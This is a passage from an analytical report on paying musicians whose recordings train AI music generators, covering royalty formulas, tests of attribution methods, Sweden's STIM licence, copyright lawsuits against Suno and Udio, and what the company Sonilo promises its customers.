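The pool also has to be divided between recordings and compositions. Musical AI scores them separately, but the scores don't determine each group's share of the money. If the contract gave each group half the pool, and A had 60% of the influence among recordings but only 20% among compositions, A would get $3,000 for its recordings and $1,000 for its compositions. SOCAN says Musical AI's reports "can support" compensation, but the contract has to set the payment terms.

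### How much should depend on an uncertain score?

The influence-based payments in the table assume that the scores are right. If the software reported 50% for A instead of 60%, A would lose $1,000. Zhang and colleagues propose reducing this risk by combining a fixed fee with a royalty, and making the royalty smaller when the scores are less reliable. Their payment rule is

$$w = f + \rho\,\hat a\,\pi$$

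where $w$ is the payment for one catalogue, $f$ is the fixed fee, $\rho$ is the royalty rate, $\hat a$ is the catalogue's measured contribution, and $\pi$ is the revenue for the period. Multiplying the last two gives the attributed revenue.

Suppose A has a fixed fee of $2,000 and a royalty rate of 25%. If revenue is $10,000 and A's measured contribution is 60%, A's attributed revenue is $6,000. A then gets a royalty of $1,500, for a total payment of $3,500. If the software reported 50%, A would get $3,250, so the same error would now cost A $250 instead of $1,000.

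To choose the rate, Zhang and colleagues first define informativeness, which describes how well the measured score tracks the true contribution:

$$I = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a, a^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)}$$

Here $a^*$ is the true contribution. The covariance on top measures how much the score and the true contribution rise and fall together, and the variance below measures how much the score varies. Suppose a catalogue's measured scores over three months are 20, 40 and 60, but its true contributions are 30, 40 and 50. The scores differ from their average by −20, 0 and 20, and the true contributions differ from theirs by −10, 0 and 10. Multiplying each month's two differences and adding the products gives 400. Squaring the scores' differences and adding the squares gives 800. Informativeness is 400/800, or 0.5, which means that when the score rises by ten points, the true contribution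 typically rises by five.

The researchers then choose the royalty rate that maximises

$$\rho\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a, a^*) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\rho^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)$$

The first term rewards payments that follow true contributions. The second penalises unpredictable income, and α (alpha) is the rights holder's aversion to risk. This version leaves out revenue, which multiplies both terms equally and doesn't change the best rate. Because the penalty grows with the square of the rate, it eventually overtakes the benefit. The best rate is

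$$\rho^* = \frac{I}{\alpha}$$

limited to between 0 and 1. If informativeness is 0.5 and α is 2, the rate is 0.25, so the rights holder gets 25% of the attributed revenue on top of the fixed fee. Setting the variance to 1 makes it easy to check. A rate of 0.10 scores 0.040, a rate of 0.25 scores 0.0625, and a rate of 0.40 scores 0.040 again. If the scores were perfect, the best rate would double to 50%. If informativeness stayed at 0.5 but α were only 0.4, the formula would give 125%, which the limit cuts to 100%.

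Informativeness, as defined, does not measure consistent bias. If the software reported every contribution as exactly ten points too low, the scores would still rise and fall perfectly with the true contributions, so informativeness would be 1. But the rights holder would be underpaid every month unless the fixed fee made up for it. The theory also measures scores as differences from their average, so its royalty is an adjustment for unusually high or low contributions. A contract that pays royalties on the whole score, as in the example for A, needs a separate check for consistent bias.

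### Tests on 122 catalogues

Zhang and colleagues tested how large a royalty existing attribution methods could justify. For audio, they fine-tuned Stable Audio Open on 475 Creative Commons tracks by 22 artists, then repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different artist's catalogue each time. They generated 200 pieces with the full model and compared how well the full and reduced models predicted them. In 97.6% of the 4,400 combinations of artist and output, leaving out the catalogue made the prediction worse, as expected.

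They compared these results with scores from EKFAC, a type of influence function, and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models. The correlation across artists was 0.188 for EKFAC and 0.177 for D-TRAK. The correlation between rankings was only about 0.05 for both. The methods found a real signal, but for any one output they ranked the artists little better than chance.

The methods also used very different scales. For a typical artist, EKFAC's scores changed about 8,000 times as much as the true contribution, and D-TRAK's about five times as much. Converting scores to percentages wouldn't remove this difference, because its size varies by artist. For six of the 22 artists under EKFAC and three under D-TRAK, scores fell when the true contribution rose. A royalty based on uncorrected scores would pay these artists less for the outputs they had contributed to most. The benchmark formula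 sets their royalty rate to zero, so they would receive only the fixed fee.

With α set to 2, neither method produced scores precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee for any artist. A classical artist with 31 tracks qualified under D-TRAK, but only when α was 1 or less. The researchers put the typical signal-to-noise ratio, which compares variation in the true contribution with variation in the error, at about 0.05. That corresponds to an informativeness of about 0.048 and a royalty rate of 2.4%, which would be about $143 on attributed revenue of $6,000.

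The second test used symbolic music, meaning notes instead of audio. The researchers fine-tuned a model on melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, generated 500 pieces per model, and tested LoGra and TRAK. LoGra did clearly better, but neither method was precise enough to justify a mainly royalty-based contract for any artist.

These results support paying individual artists fixed fees when the scores come from the methods tested. They are weaker evidence about Sonilo's suppliers, because the audio catalogues tested held only ten to 50 tracks each, and a supplier such as Shutterstock has far more. The larger catalogues' true contributions varied more, which gives attribution methods more to detect. Sonilo could reasonably use attribution to divide money between its suppliers, then let each supplier pay its artists by a simpler rule.

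The experiments may also understate how well the methods work. Zhang and colleagues describe retraining the model once for each missing catalogue, so some of the "true" differences may be due to chance. For most of the audio artists, the uncertainty was too large to rule out a correlation of zero, and some of the results in the wrong direction could also be due to chance. They also calculated informativeness across individual outputs, whereas a royalty would cover a month's outputs together, which would even out the random errors.

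### Would a company offer a royalty at all?

The formula for the best rate assumes that someone wants payments to follow contributions. In the same framework, a company that cares only about profit sets the royalty to zero. Suppose a trio would license its album for a guaranteed $1,000. If Sonilo offered part of the money as an unpredictable royalty, the trio might want $1,050 on average to make up for the risk. Sonilo would then pay an average of $50 more for the same recordings. It would need some other reason to offer a royalty, such as pressure from a regulator or a supplier with bargaining power, or a wish to be seen as fair.

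In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues instead assume that musicians choose how much effort to put into their music, so a royalty gives them a reason to make recordings that are more useful to the model. For three illustrative artists, the best rate rises to about 98% of attributed revenue, compared with at most 38% under the main formula. Beyond a certain point, though, a higher rate can reduce effort because the extra risk outweighs the extra reward.

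This matters more for some of Sonilo's sources than for others. A composer who regularly writes for a stock library could respond to a royalty by writing more music that would improve the model. A jazz trio can't change an album it has already released, and is unlikely to plan its next one around a small payment from an AI company.

The model also leaves out cash flow, a practical reason to offer royalties. In the model, the company is indifferent between a guaranteed payment and an uncertain one with the same average. A start-up with $11 million in funding may prefer to pay suppliers after customers have paid, even if this costs more in the long run. A musician who expects Sonilo to grow may also accept more risk for a share of the growth.

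The way the model sets the fixed fee is more troubling for musicians. When a single company makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, it sets the fee just high enough for the musician to accept. A trio that could earn the equivalent of $500 without the licence gets a contract worth $500 to it. The researchers also assume that AI music competes with musicians' other work. If that competition cut what the trio could earn without the licence to $400, the contract would be worth $400 too. A more precise score changes the mix of fee and royalty, but not the contract's total value to this trio. Competition between companies can raise the offer, and a major label could bargain for a share of the gains.

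Zhang and colleagues argue against giving everyone the same rate, because musicians with distinctive styles are likely to leave first and are the hardest to replace. That is plausible, but a uniform rate, though cruder, would be easier to defend. Setting individual rates requires knowing how informative the scores are for each musician, which their experiment could hardly establish. Someone would also have to explain to two artists on the same label why one of them gets a lower royalty because of the software's weaknesses.

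The framework also assumes that suppliers' catalogues don't overlap, although they often do. It further assumes that both sides know how reliable the scores are, which would require Sonilo or Musical AI to publish accuracy figures.

### Sweden's combination of equal shares and attribution

STIM, the Swedish collecting society, already has a licence under which some of the money depends on attribution. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that the first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make AI-generated songs, and that Sureel traces the outputs. The agreement covers STIM's 100,000 members, although RouteNote, a music distributor, described the first phase as a pilot with "only a limited number of works".

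An AI company pays for training and again for the music it generates. STIM divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence. It divides the money for generated music by attribution where the results are reliable, and otherwise by how the company used the works in its training data.

Suppose a licence covers 1,000 works and brings in $5,000 for training and $5,000 for outputs. Every work gets $5 of the training money. A work with 2% of the measured influence also gets $100 of the output money, while a work with no measured influence gets nothing more. If STIM decided the attribution was unreliable, and the company had used every work equally, each work would get $10 in total.

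This looks like a sensible response to the problem Zhang and colleagues identify, because every songwriter gets something for training and the money that depends on attribution has a fallback. But STIM doesn't explain how reliable attribution must be to avoid the fallback. A work with strong measured influence would lose $95 if the fallback applied, so its owner would want to know who decides that and on what evidence.

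STIM is also more cautious about the technology than its launch publicity was. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, an announcement on the website of CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, promised revenue that would be "auditable in real time". In its own explanation, STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially requires monthly analyses, partly to evaluate the technology.

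The licence is open to any AI company that meets STIM's criteria, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license*. Sonilo could use the same payment structure without taking the licence. Its suppliers could ask for a training fee that doesn't depend on attribution, a separate payment for outputs, and a written rule for months when the scores fail a reliability test.

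### How people could game the scores

Once scores determine payments, people have a reason to change them. Zhang and colleagues consider what would happen if rights holders could alter their own scores before reporting them. Rights holders who made their scores more erratic would only hurt themselves, because they would face more risk for the same average payment. Inflating the scores would earn them more unless someone checked.

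A rights holder can manipulate scores more subtly by making them steadier without changing the average. For example, a rights holder with scores of 20, 40 and 60 could report 26, 40 and 54. The average payment stays the same, but the fixed fee still compensates for a risk that the rights holder has partly removed. The researchers prove that no fee-plus-royalty contract can make this unprofitable. A statistical test could usually detect a 30% reduction in the spread, but only after about 50 billing periods, or more than four years of monthly payments.

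Most of this problem disappears if Musical AI calculates the scores, as seems likely, instead of rights holders reporting their own. Rights holders could still try to influence their scores through the music they supply. If the software relied on similarity, an artist could upload many slight variations of a track that resembled popular outputs, hoping to fill the list of closest matches. An artist could even make soundtracks with Sonilo, release them through a distributor, and offer them back as training data. These soundtracks would naturally resemble Sonilo's other outputs. Scores based on retraining would be harder to inflate with near-duplicates.

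Customers could also exploit the payments. Suppose Sonilo pools 30% of subscription revenue for rights holders and divides it equally among soundtracks. If the average Pro subscriber makes five, each soundtrack pays out about 90 cents. A musician could buy a $14.99 subscription and use the full monthly allowance to generate 100 one-minute tracks from text descriptions of their own style. Those tracks would pay out about $90, so the musician would profit if their catalogue got more than a sixth of the credit. Dividing each subscriber's money only among that subscriber's own soundtracks would prevent this, because the musician could get back at most $4.50.

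Lower scores for outside catalogues could also save Sonilo money if the contract pays only for influence above some level, or lets Sonilo keep the money credited to music it owns. If rights holders always get a fixed percentage of revenue, Sonilo has little reason to care which of them gets it. Nothing suggests that Sonilo lowers scores to save money, but its suppliers could prevent it by insisting that the whole pool go to outside rights holders.

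### Very small payments

Even if influence scores were accurate and honestly reported, most artists would earn very little. Suppose the trio's ten-track album is part of a training set of 100,000 tracks and has an average influence of 0.01%. If rights holders get 30% of a one-minute soundtrack sold for 54 cents, about 16 cents goes into the pool, and the album's share is less than two-thousandths of a cent. If Sonilo sold 10,000 of these soundtracks a day for a year, the album would earn about $59. After Symphonic's 20%, the trio would have $47 to divide, or less than $16 each.

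When payments are this small, it would be fairer to record every amount and wait until an artist's balance is worth transferring than to set a minimum influence level for each soundtrack. A minimum of even 0.1% could permanently exclude the trio, although its share adds up over millions of soundtracks. The money would go to the few catalogues with the highest scores. Recording every amount requires more bookkeeping, but the payment system has to handle only one transfer per artist.

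Tracing also has to be cheap enough to leave money to divide. If it cost two cents a soundtrack, it would use up about an eighth of the 16 cents, whoever paid for it. Tracing only a random sample would save money and work well for a large supplier. But a sample could easily miss most of the trio's influence in a given month, because its music might matter to only a few unusual soundtracks.

### How exact do royalties need to be?

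Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) notes that some companies consider detailed attribution unrealistic. But existing royalties aren't exact either. A bar can buy a blanket licence for background music without reporting every song, and a film producer usually negotiates a price for a song without calculating how much it contributes to the film. Musicians accept these arrangements because they often wouldn't be paid at all otherwise.

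However, most existing approximations begin with something people can count or agree on. Spotify's pro-rata system is a crude measure of how much listeners value a song, but an auditor can check the streams against a log. The price of a song in a film may be too low, but both sides know it before they sign. An influence score estimates something no one observes, and it can change when the software does. A musician whose payment halves after an update can't tell whether the model changed, the customers changed, or the earlier payments were wrong.

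Contracts can deal with some of this without better science. They can keep the attribution software on one version for a year, require the old and new versions to run side by side before a change, and set out whether Sonilo will correct past payments if a test finds an error. They can also guarantee part of the payment. A supplier that gets 70% of its money as a fixed fee or pro-rata share can tolerate much larger errors in the remaining 30% than one whose whole income depends on the scores.

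## Which legal risks do licences and attribution reports reduce?

AI music can infringe copyright in two ways. A company may copy recordings unlawfully to train its model, and the finished model may generate a track that copies too much of an existing song. Claims over training are normally made against the AI company, while claims over a generated track can also be made against the advertising agency or YouTuber who publishes it. Sonilo's licences mainly reduce the risk of claims over training. Musical AI's reports help to divide money but don't settle either kind of claim.

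### The cases against Suno and Udio

In June 2024, the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio for training song generators on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. McBrearty's *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance* (2026) points out that these settlements are private contracts, which set no precedent and create no rights for artists outside the deals. Settlements can also harm customers. According to Sonilo's *Which AI Music Tools Are Safest for Commercial Video Soundtracks?* (2026), Udio turned off downloads immediately after settling with Universal, so people who had built their work around it could no longer download their own tracks.

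Sony is the only major label without a Udio deal, according to *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (Moon, 2026). In July 2026, Sony sued Udio a second time, over 30,117 recordings, after the judge refused to let it add them to the first lawsuit.

Universal and Sony are also still suing Suno in Boston. Their original case covers 560 recordings, and in September 2026 they filed a second over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). US law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so damages could theoretically reach $84 million in the first case and about $9 billion in the second.

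According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admits that it built its models from millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a downloading tool called YT-DLP, but denies that this was unlawful. The labels also accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's download protection, an act that US law treats separately from copying.

On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it rules on fair use, Suno's main defence, in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on the same day the judge set a deadline of 22 June 2027 for motions that could decide the first case without a trial. A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

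### Suno's licensed models

On 9 September 2026, Suno released v6, a set of models developed with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe, and retired its older models. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on licensed data and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. The user data records which of two generated versions people preferred and excludes audio they uploaded.

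This should make v6 easier to defend, but it doesn't undo the copying behind the older models. Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony object to v6 as well, alleging that Suno trained it indirectly on unlicensed music. This could conceivably have happened through the preference data. If users were choosing between songs from the older models, their choices carried some information from those models into v6, though a court might well find that too indirect to matter.

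Licences from record companies can also leave songwriters' claims open. On 21 October, the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno over 1,050 compositions, including "Papa Don't Preach". A Warner label released Madonna's recording of that song, but Reservoir says it controls the composition. Reservoir wants up to $157.5 million for the copying and about $29 million more for bypassing access controls and removing copyright information, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). It also wants the court to impound or destroy unauthorised copies, including any inside the model's parameters. Such an order could take a model off the market, which would hurt Suno and its customers.

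SOCAN sued Suno in Canada in September, soon after recognising Musical AI as an approved technology partner. It evidently thinks attribution should supplement a licence, not replace it.

### The fair-use defence

Fair use is a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Suno argues that any copying happened in a back-end process that the public never sees, to make a new product. It can admit copying whole recordings and still argue that the songs its models generate are new.

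Rights holders respond mainly with arguments about the market. The labels argue that generated music dilutes it, because many new songs can reduce demand for existing ones even if none of them is a copy. Reservoir argues that Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe prove there is a working market for training licences, so a company that takes music for free deprives the music's owners of a fee. Sonilo's deals with Shutterstock and Symphonic also support this argument.

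One objection to counting lost licence fees as harm is that the argument is circular, because owners lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one, and the court has to decide whether it does. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco accepted this objection in cases about books, and ruled that training by Anthropic and Meta was fair use. But both rulings still leave Suno at legal risk. Judge Vince Chhabria thought market dilution could defeat the defence in a case with better evidence, and Judge William Alsup held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. A company that took its training data from YouTube may face a similar argument about how it got the music.

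The first US appeal ruling on AI training and fair use went against the AI company, Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the trial judge found that the first and fourth fair use factors favoured Thomson Reuters and outweighed the other two. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that the harm he identified included harm to Thomson Reuters' right to sell its data for AI training.

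On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the result. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, emphasised that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomes the ruling for a rights holders' group, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

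The ruling doesn't bind the courts hearing the Suno cases, and Suno can point to a large difference. Ross's AI only found passages in existing court opinions, whereas Suno's generates new music. Other differences hurt Suno. Songs are more creative than headnotes, so copyright protects them more strongly. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Ross could also argue that nobody else was using headnotes for AI, but Suno can hardly say that about music. The ruling probably improves the labels' chances, but the outcome is still unpredictable.

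A valid licence lets Sonilo avoid this argument for the recordings and compositions it covers, which is probably the greatest legal benefit of its approach. If the courts decide that unlicensed training is fair use, the benefit in the United States will shrink, and Sonilo will have paid for permission that its competitors didn't need.

### GEMA's case in Munich

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German collecting society, in a case against Suno about six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The judgment is not final, and the court has yet to settle any damages, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

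The court found four separate infringements, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports, citing the law firm Bird & Bird:

- copying the songs in the United States to train the model
- keeping memorised copies inside the model in Germany
- making the model available to the public
- reproducing the songs in its outputs and making those available

For the first, the German judges applied US law and rejected fair use. They found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions.

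The court's second finding, which matters most for other AI companies, was that the model contained copies of the songs, because people could get them back out of it. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds the song. An English court had reached the opposite conclusion in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

If the Munich ruling survives an appeal, a licence that covers only copying for training would not be enough in Germany. Sonilo would also need permission to offer a model that had memorised a song and to generate outputs that reproduced it. Its contracts with Shutterstock and Symphonic may grant these permissions, but their terms are private. Companies that license music face this risk as well as those that scrape it, because a model can memorise a recording either way.

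### When does a soundtrack infringe?

In the United States, someone who claims that a track copies their song generally has to prove that the defendant actually copied from the song and that the track and the song are substantially similar in the parts that copyright protects. McBrearty, a forensic musicologist who testifies in such cases, describes the usual analysis as transcription, filtration and comparison. An expert writes out both pieces, sets aside what any musician is free to use, such as a common chord progression or drum pattern, and compares the rest.

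Suppose an existing song has the hook E–G–A–C–B–G–D–E, over the chords C, G, A minor and F. Sonilo generates an electronic soundtrack for a bank's advert with the melody F♯–A–B–D–C♯–A–E–F♯, in the same rhythm. Each note is one whole tone higher, so the melodies match once an expert moves them into the same key. The expert would disregard the chords, which thousands of songs use, but the melody could be enough for a claim if it is original and important to the existing song.

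An attribution report might give that song only 1% of the influence, because the melody is just one part of what the software measures and the soundtrack's synthesisers, drums and mix could all come from other recordings. Similarity software may also miss the problem, since it was much worse at melodies than at instruments in Yu and Liu's tests.

Suppose a piano soundtrack gets 60% of its influence from a jazz trio's album. The soundtrack has the album's soft touch, slow pace and room sound, and uses an ordinary jazz chord progression, but it has none of the trio's melodies. A contract may entitle the trio to most of the royalty, but the trio probably has no infringement claim. Under US law, the copyright in a recording protects only the actual recorded sounds, so another musician may imitate them closely in a new performance. It is less clear how courts will treat a model that regenerates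 a recording almost exactly.

An attribution report could still matter in court, and it might not help Sonilo. To prove copying, a songwriter usually has to show that the defendant had access to the song. If a report lists the song as an influence, that would be strong evidence that the song was in the training data. The songwriter would still have to prove that the soundtrack copied something protected. McBrearty thinks lawyers could offer influence scores as evidence, but expects a competent opposing expert to rebut them easily, because the scores don't separate protected expression from common material.

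### Why paying a share is not clearance

Clearing a soundtrack means getting permission from everyone whose protected work appears in it, or establishing that it contains no protected work. Paying a songwriter an attributed share does neither by itself. A songwriter credited with 1% of the influence on a one-minute soundtrack might earn less than a fifth of a cent, and few would knowingly license their best-known hook to a bank for that amount. The payment meets Sonilo's obligation under its contract, but it gives the bank permission to use the melody only if the contract grants it.

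Rights holders could agree by contract not to sue over any output for which Sonilo pays them. That promise would be worth much more to an advertising agency than a list of attribution percentages, but it would bind only those who agreed to it. A co-writer who never consented to the training licence could still sue, and so could the owner of a song that entered the training data through someone else's unlicensed cover version.

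McBrearty compares attribution payments to Content ID, the system YouTube uses to recognise recordings and then pay their owners or block the videos that use them. Content ID distributes a lot of money, but a match isn't a finding of infringement. McBrearty's legal point is sound, though he has a commercial reason to warn people against relying on attribution, because he sells pre-release reviews of whether a track is original.

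The reports could help identify soundtracks that need checking. If a report attributes 90% of the influence on a soundtrack to one recording, somebody should listen to both before the advert goes out. That check is still needed when the score is low, because the score alone would not have revealed the copied hook.

### What Sonilo promises its customers

Sonilo says on its licensing page that its music is safe for commercial videos, client work, YouTube monetisation and paid adverts if the customer is on an eligible plan. The Pro plan covers these uses and games by developers with less than $200,000 in annual revenue and funding. Film, television, broadcast and larger games require the Premium plan. No plan lets customers release a track on Spotify or Apple Music.

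The plan in force when Sonilo generates a track determines how the track can be used. If an agency makes a soundtrack on Pro for an online advert, upgrading later may not let it use the same track on television.

"Safe" here mostly means that Sonilo itself won't object. The same page makes customers responsible for any permission they need from third parties. Paying customers can download a licence certificate, but Sonilo warns that the certificate doesn't guarantee clearance for every use. The sample certificate records the track, its length, the customer's plan and the permitted uses. Its entry on training data mentions Shutterstock but none of the recordings that influenced the track. Sonilo could list those recordings if Musical AI supplied the information, but for the reasons above, the certificate still wouldn't amount to clearance.

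Sonilo also reports that it uploaded 2,000 tracks to YouTube and received no Content ID claims. This is encouraging, but even if those tracks were typical, the true claim rate could still be up to about 0.15%. At 3.6 million soundtracks a year, the rough estimate for ComfyUI's calls, that could mean 5,400 claims a year. Content ID also mainly compares recordings with other recordings, so it could easily miss a copied melody in a new arrangement.

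The company's statements about its training data don't fully agree. In a comparison with Mubert, Sonilo writes that it trains its model "exclusively on licensed catalogs". But in its June guide to safe music tools, Sonilo says its Terms of Service describe a broader mix, which may include licensed, public-domain, synthetic and user-authorised material, as well as "other lawfully used materials". That last category could include unlicensed recordings if Sonilo believed that fair use covered them. Companies often draft their terms broadly to keep their options open, so this wording isn't evidence that Sonilo has trained on unlicensed music. A customer paying extra for licensed training should still ask for the narrower promise in the contract. For sound effects, Sonilo confirms only that its sources are "compliant" and doesn't name them.

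The clearest gap is that Sonilo's public terms promise no general indemnity for intellectual property claims, as the company acknowledges in the June guide. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, often combined with a duty to defend them in court. Software companies often indemnify customers against infringement claims, but many providers of generative AI hesitate to, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If the songwriter in the example sued the bank, and the bank was on a standard plan, it would probably have to pay its own lawyers and any damages. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms in an Enterprise agreement.

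Sonilo's *Which AI Music Generators Are Safe for Commercial Video Projects?* lists indemnity against training-data claims among three protections that buyers should check for, and warns that lacking any one of them can expose buyers to legal and financial risk. Sonilo's own standard plans appear not to offer all three. Beatoven.ai, Musical AI's earlier partner, does at least promise to handle YouTube claims for its customers, according to the June guide. This is much less protection than an indemnity, but it would help with the problem most video makers are likely to encounter.

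Customers also have less control over a Sonilo soundtrack than over one they commission from a composer. According to Sonilo's *What happens to my rights if I cancel or downgrade*, the company assigns customers any rights it has in the output, but other users may receive similar or identical music, and the output may not qualify for copyright in every country. A bank's rival could therefore end up with the same soundtrack, and the bank might be unable to stop it.

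### What developers must disclose

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It covers systems offered to people in California and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The summary must state the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether any of the data is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law appears to apply to Sonilo's sound effects model. If it does, Sonilo's statement that the model's sources are "compliant" would not be enough to meet it.

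The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using an official template. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The Act defines general-purpose models as those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only makes music and sound effects may be too specialised to count, in which case Sonilo wouldn't have to publish this summary.

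Neither law requires a list of every recording, so the trio might learn from a summary that Sonilo trained on music from Symphonic, but not whether their album was included. The laws also don't require attribution for individual outputs. The closest requirement is another rule in the AI Act, which makes providers of systems that generate audio mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The mark doesn't have to identify whose recordings shaped the soundtrack.

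A musician therefore needs a contract clause that grants access to Musical AI's percentages. Shutterstock or Symphonic could ask for such a clause when negotiating with Sonilo, but the trio would receive the reports only if Symphonic's own contract required it to pass them on.
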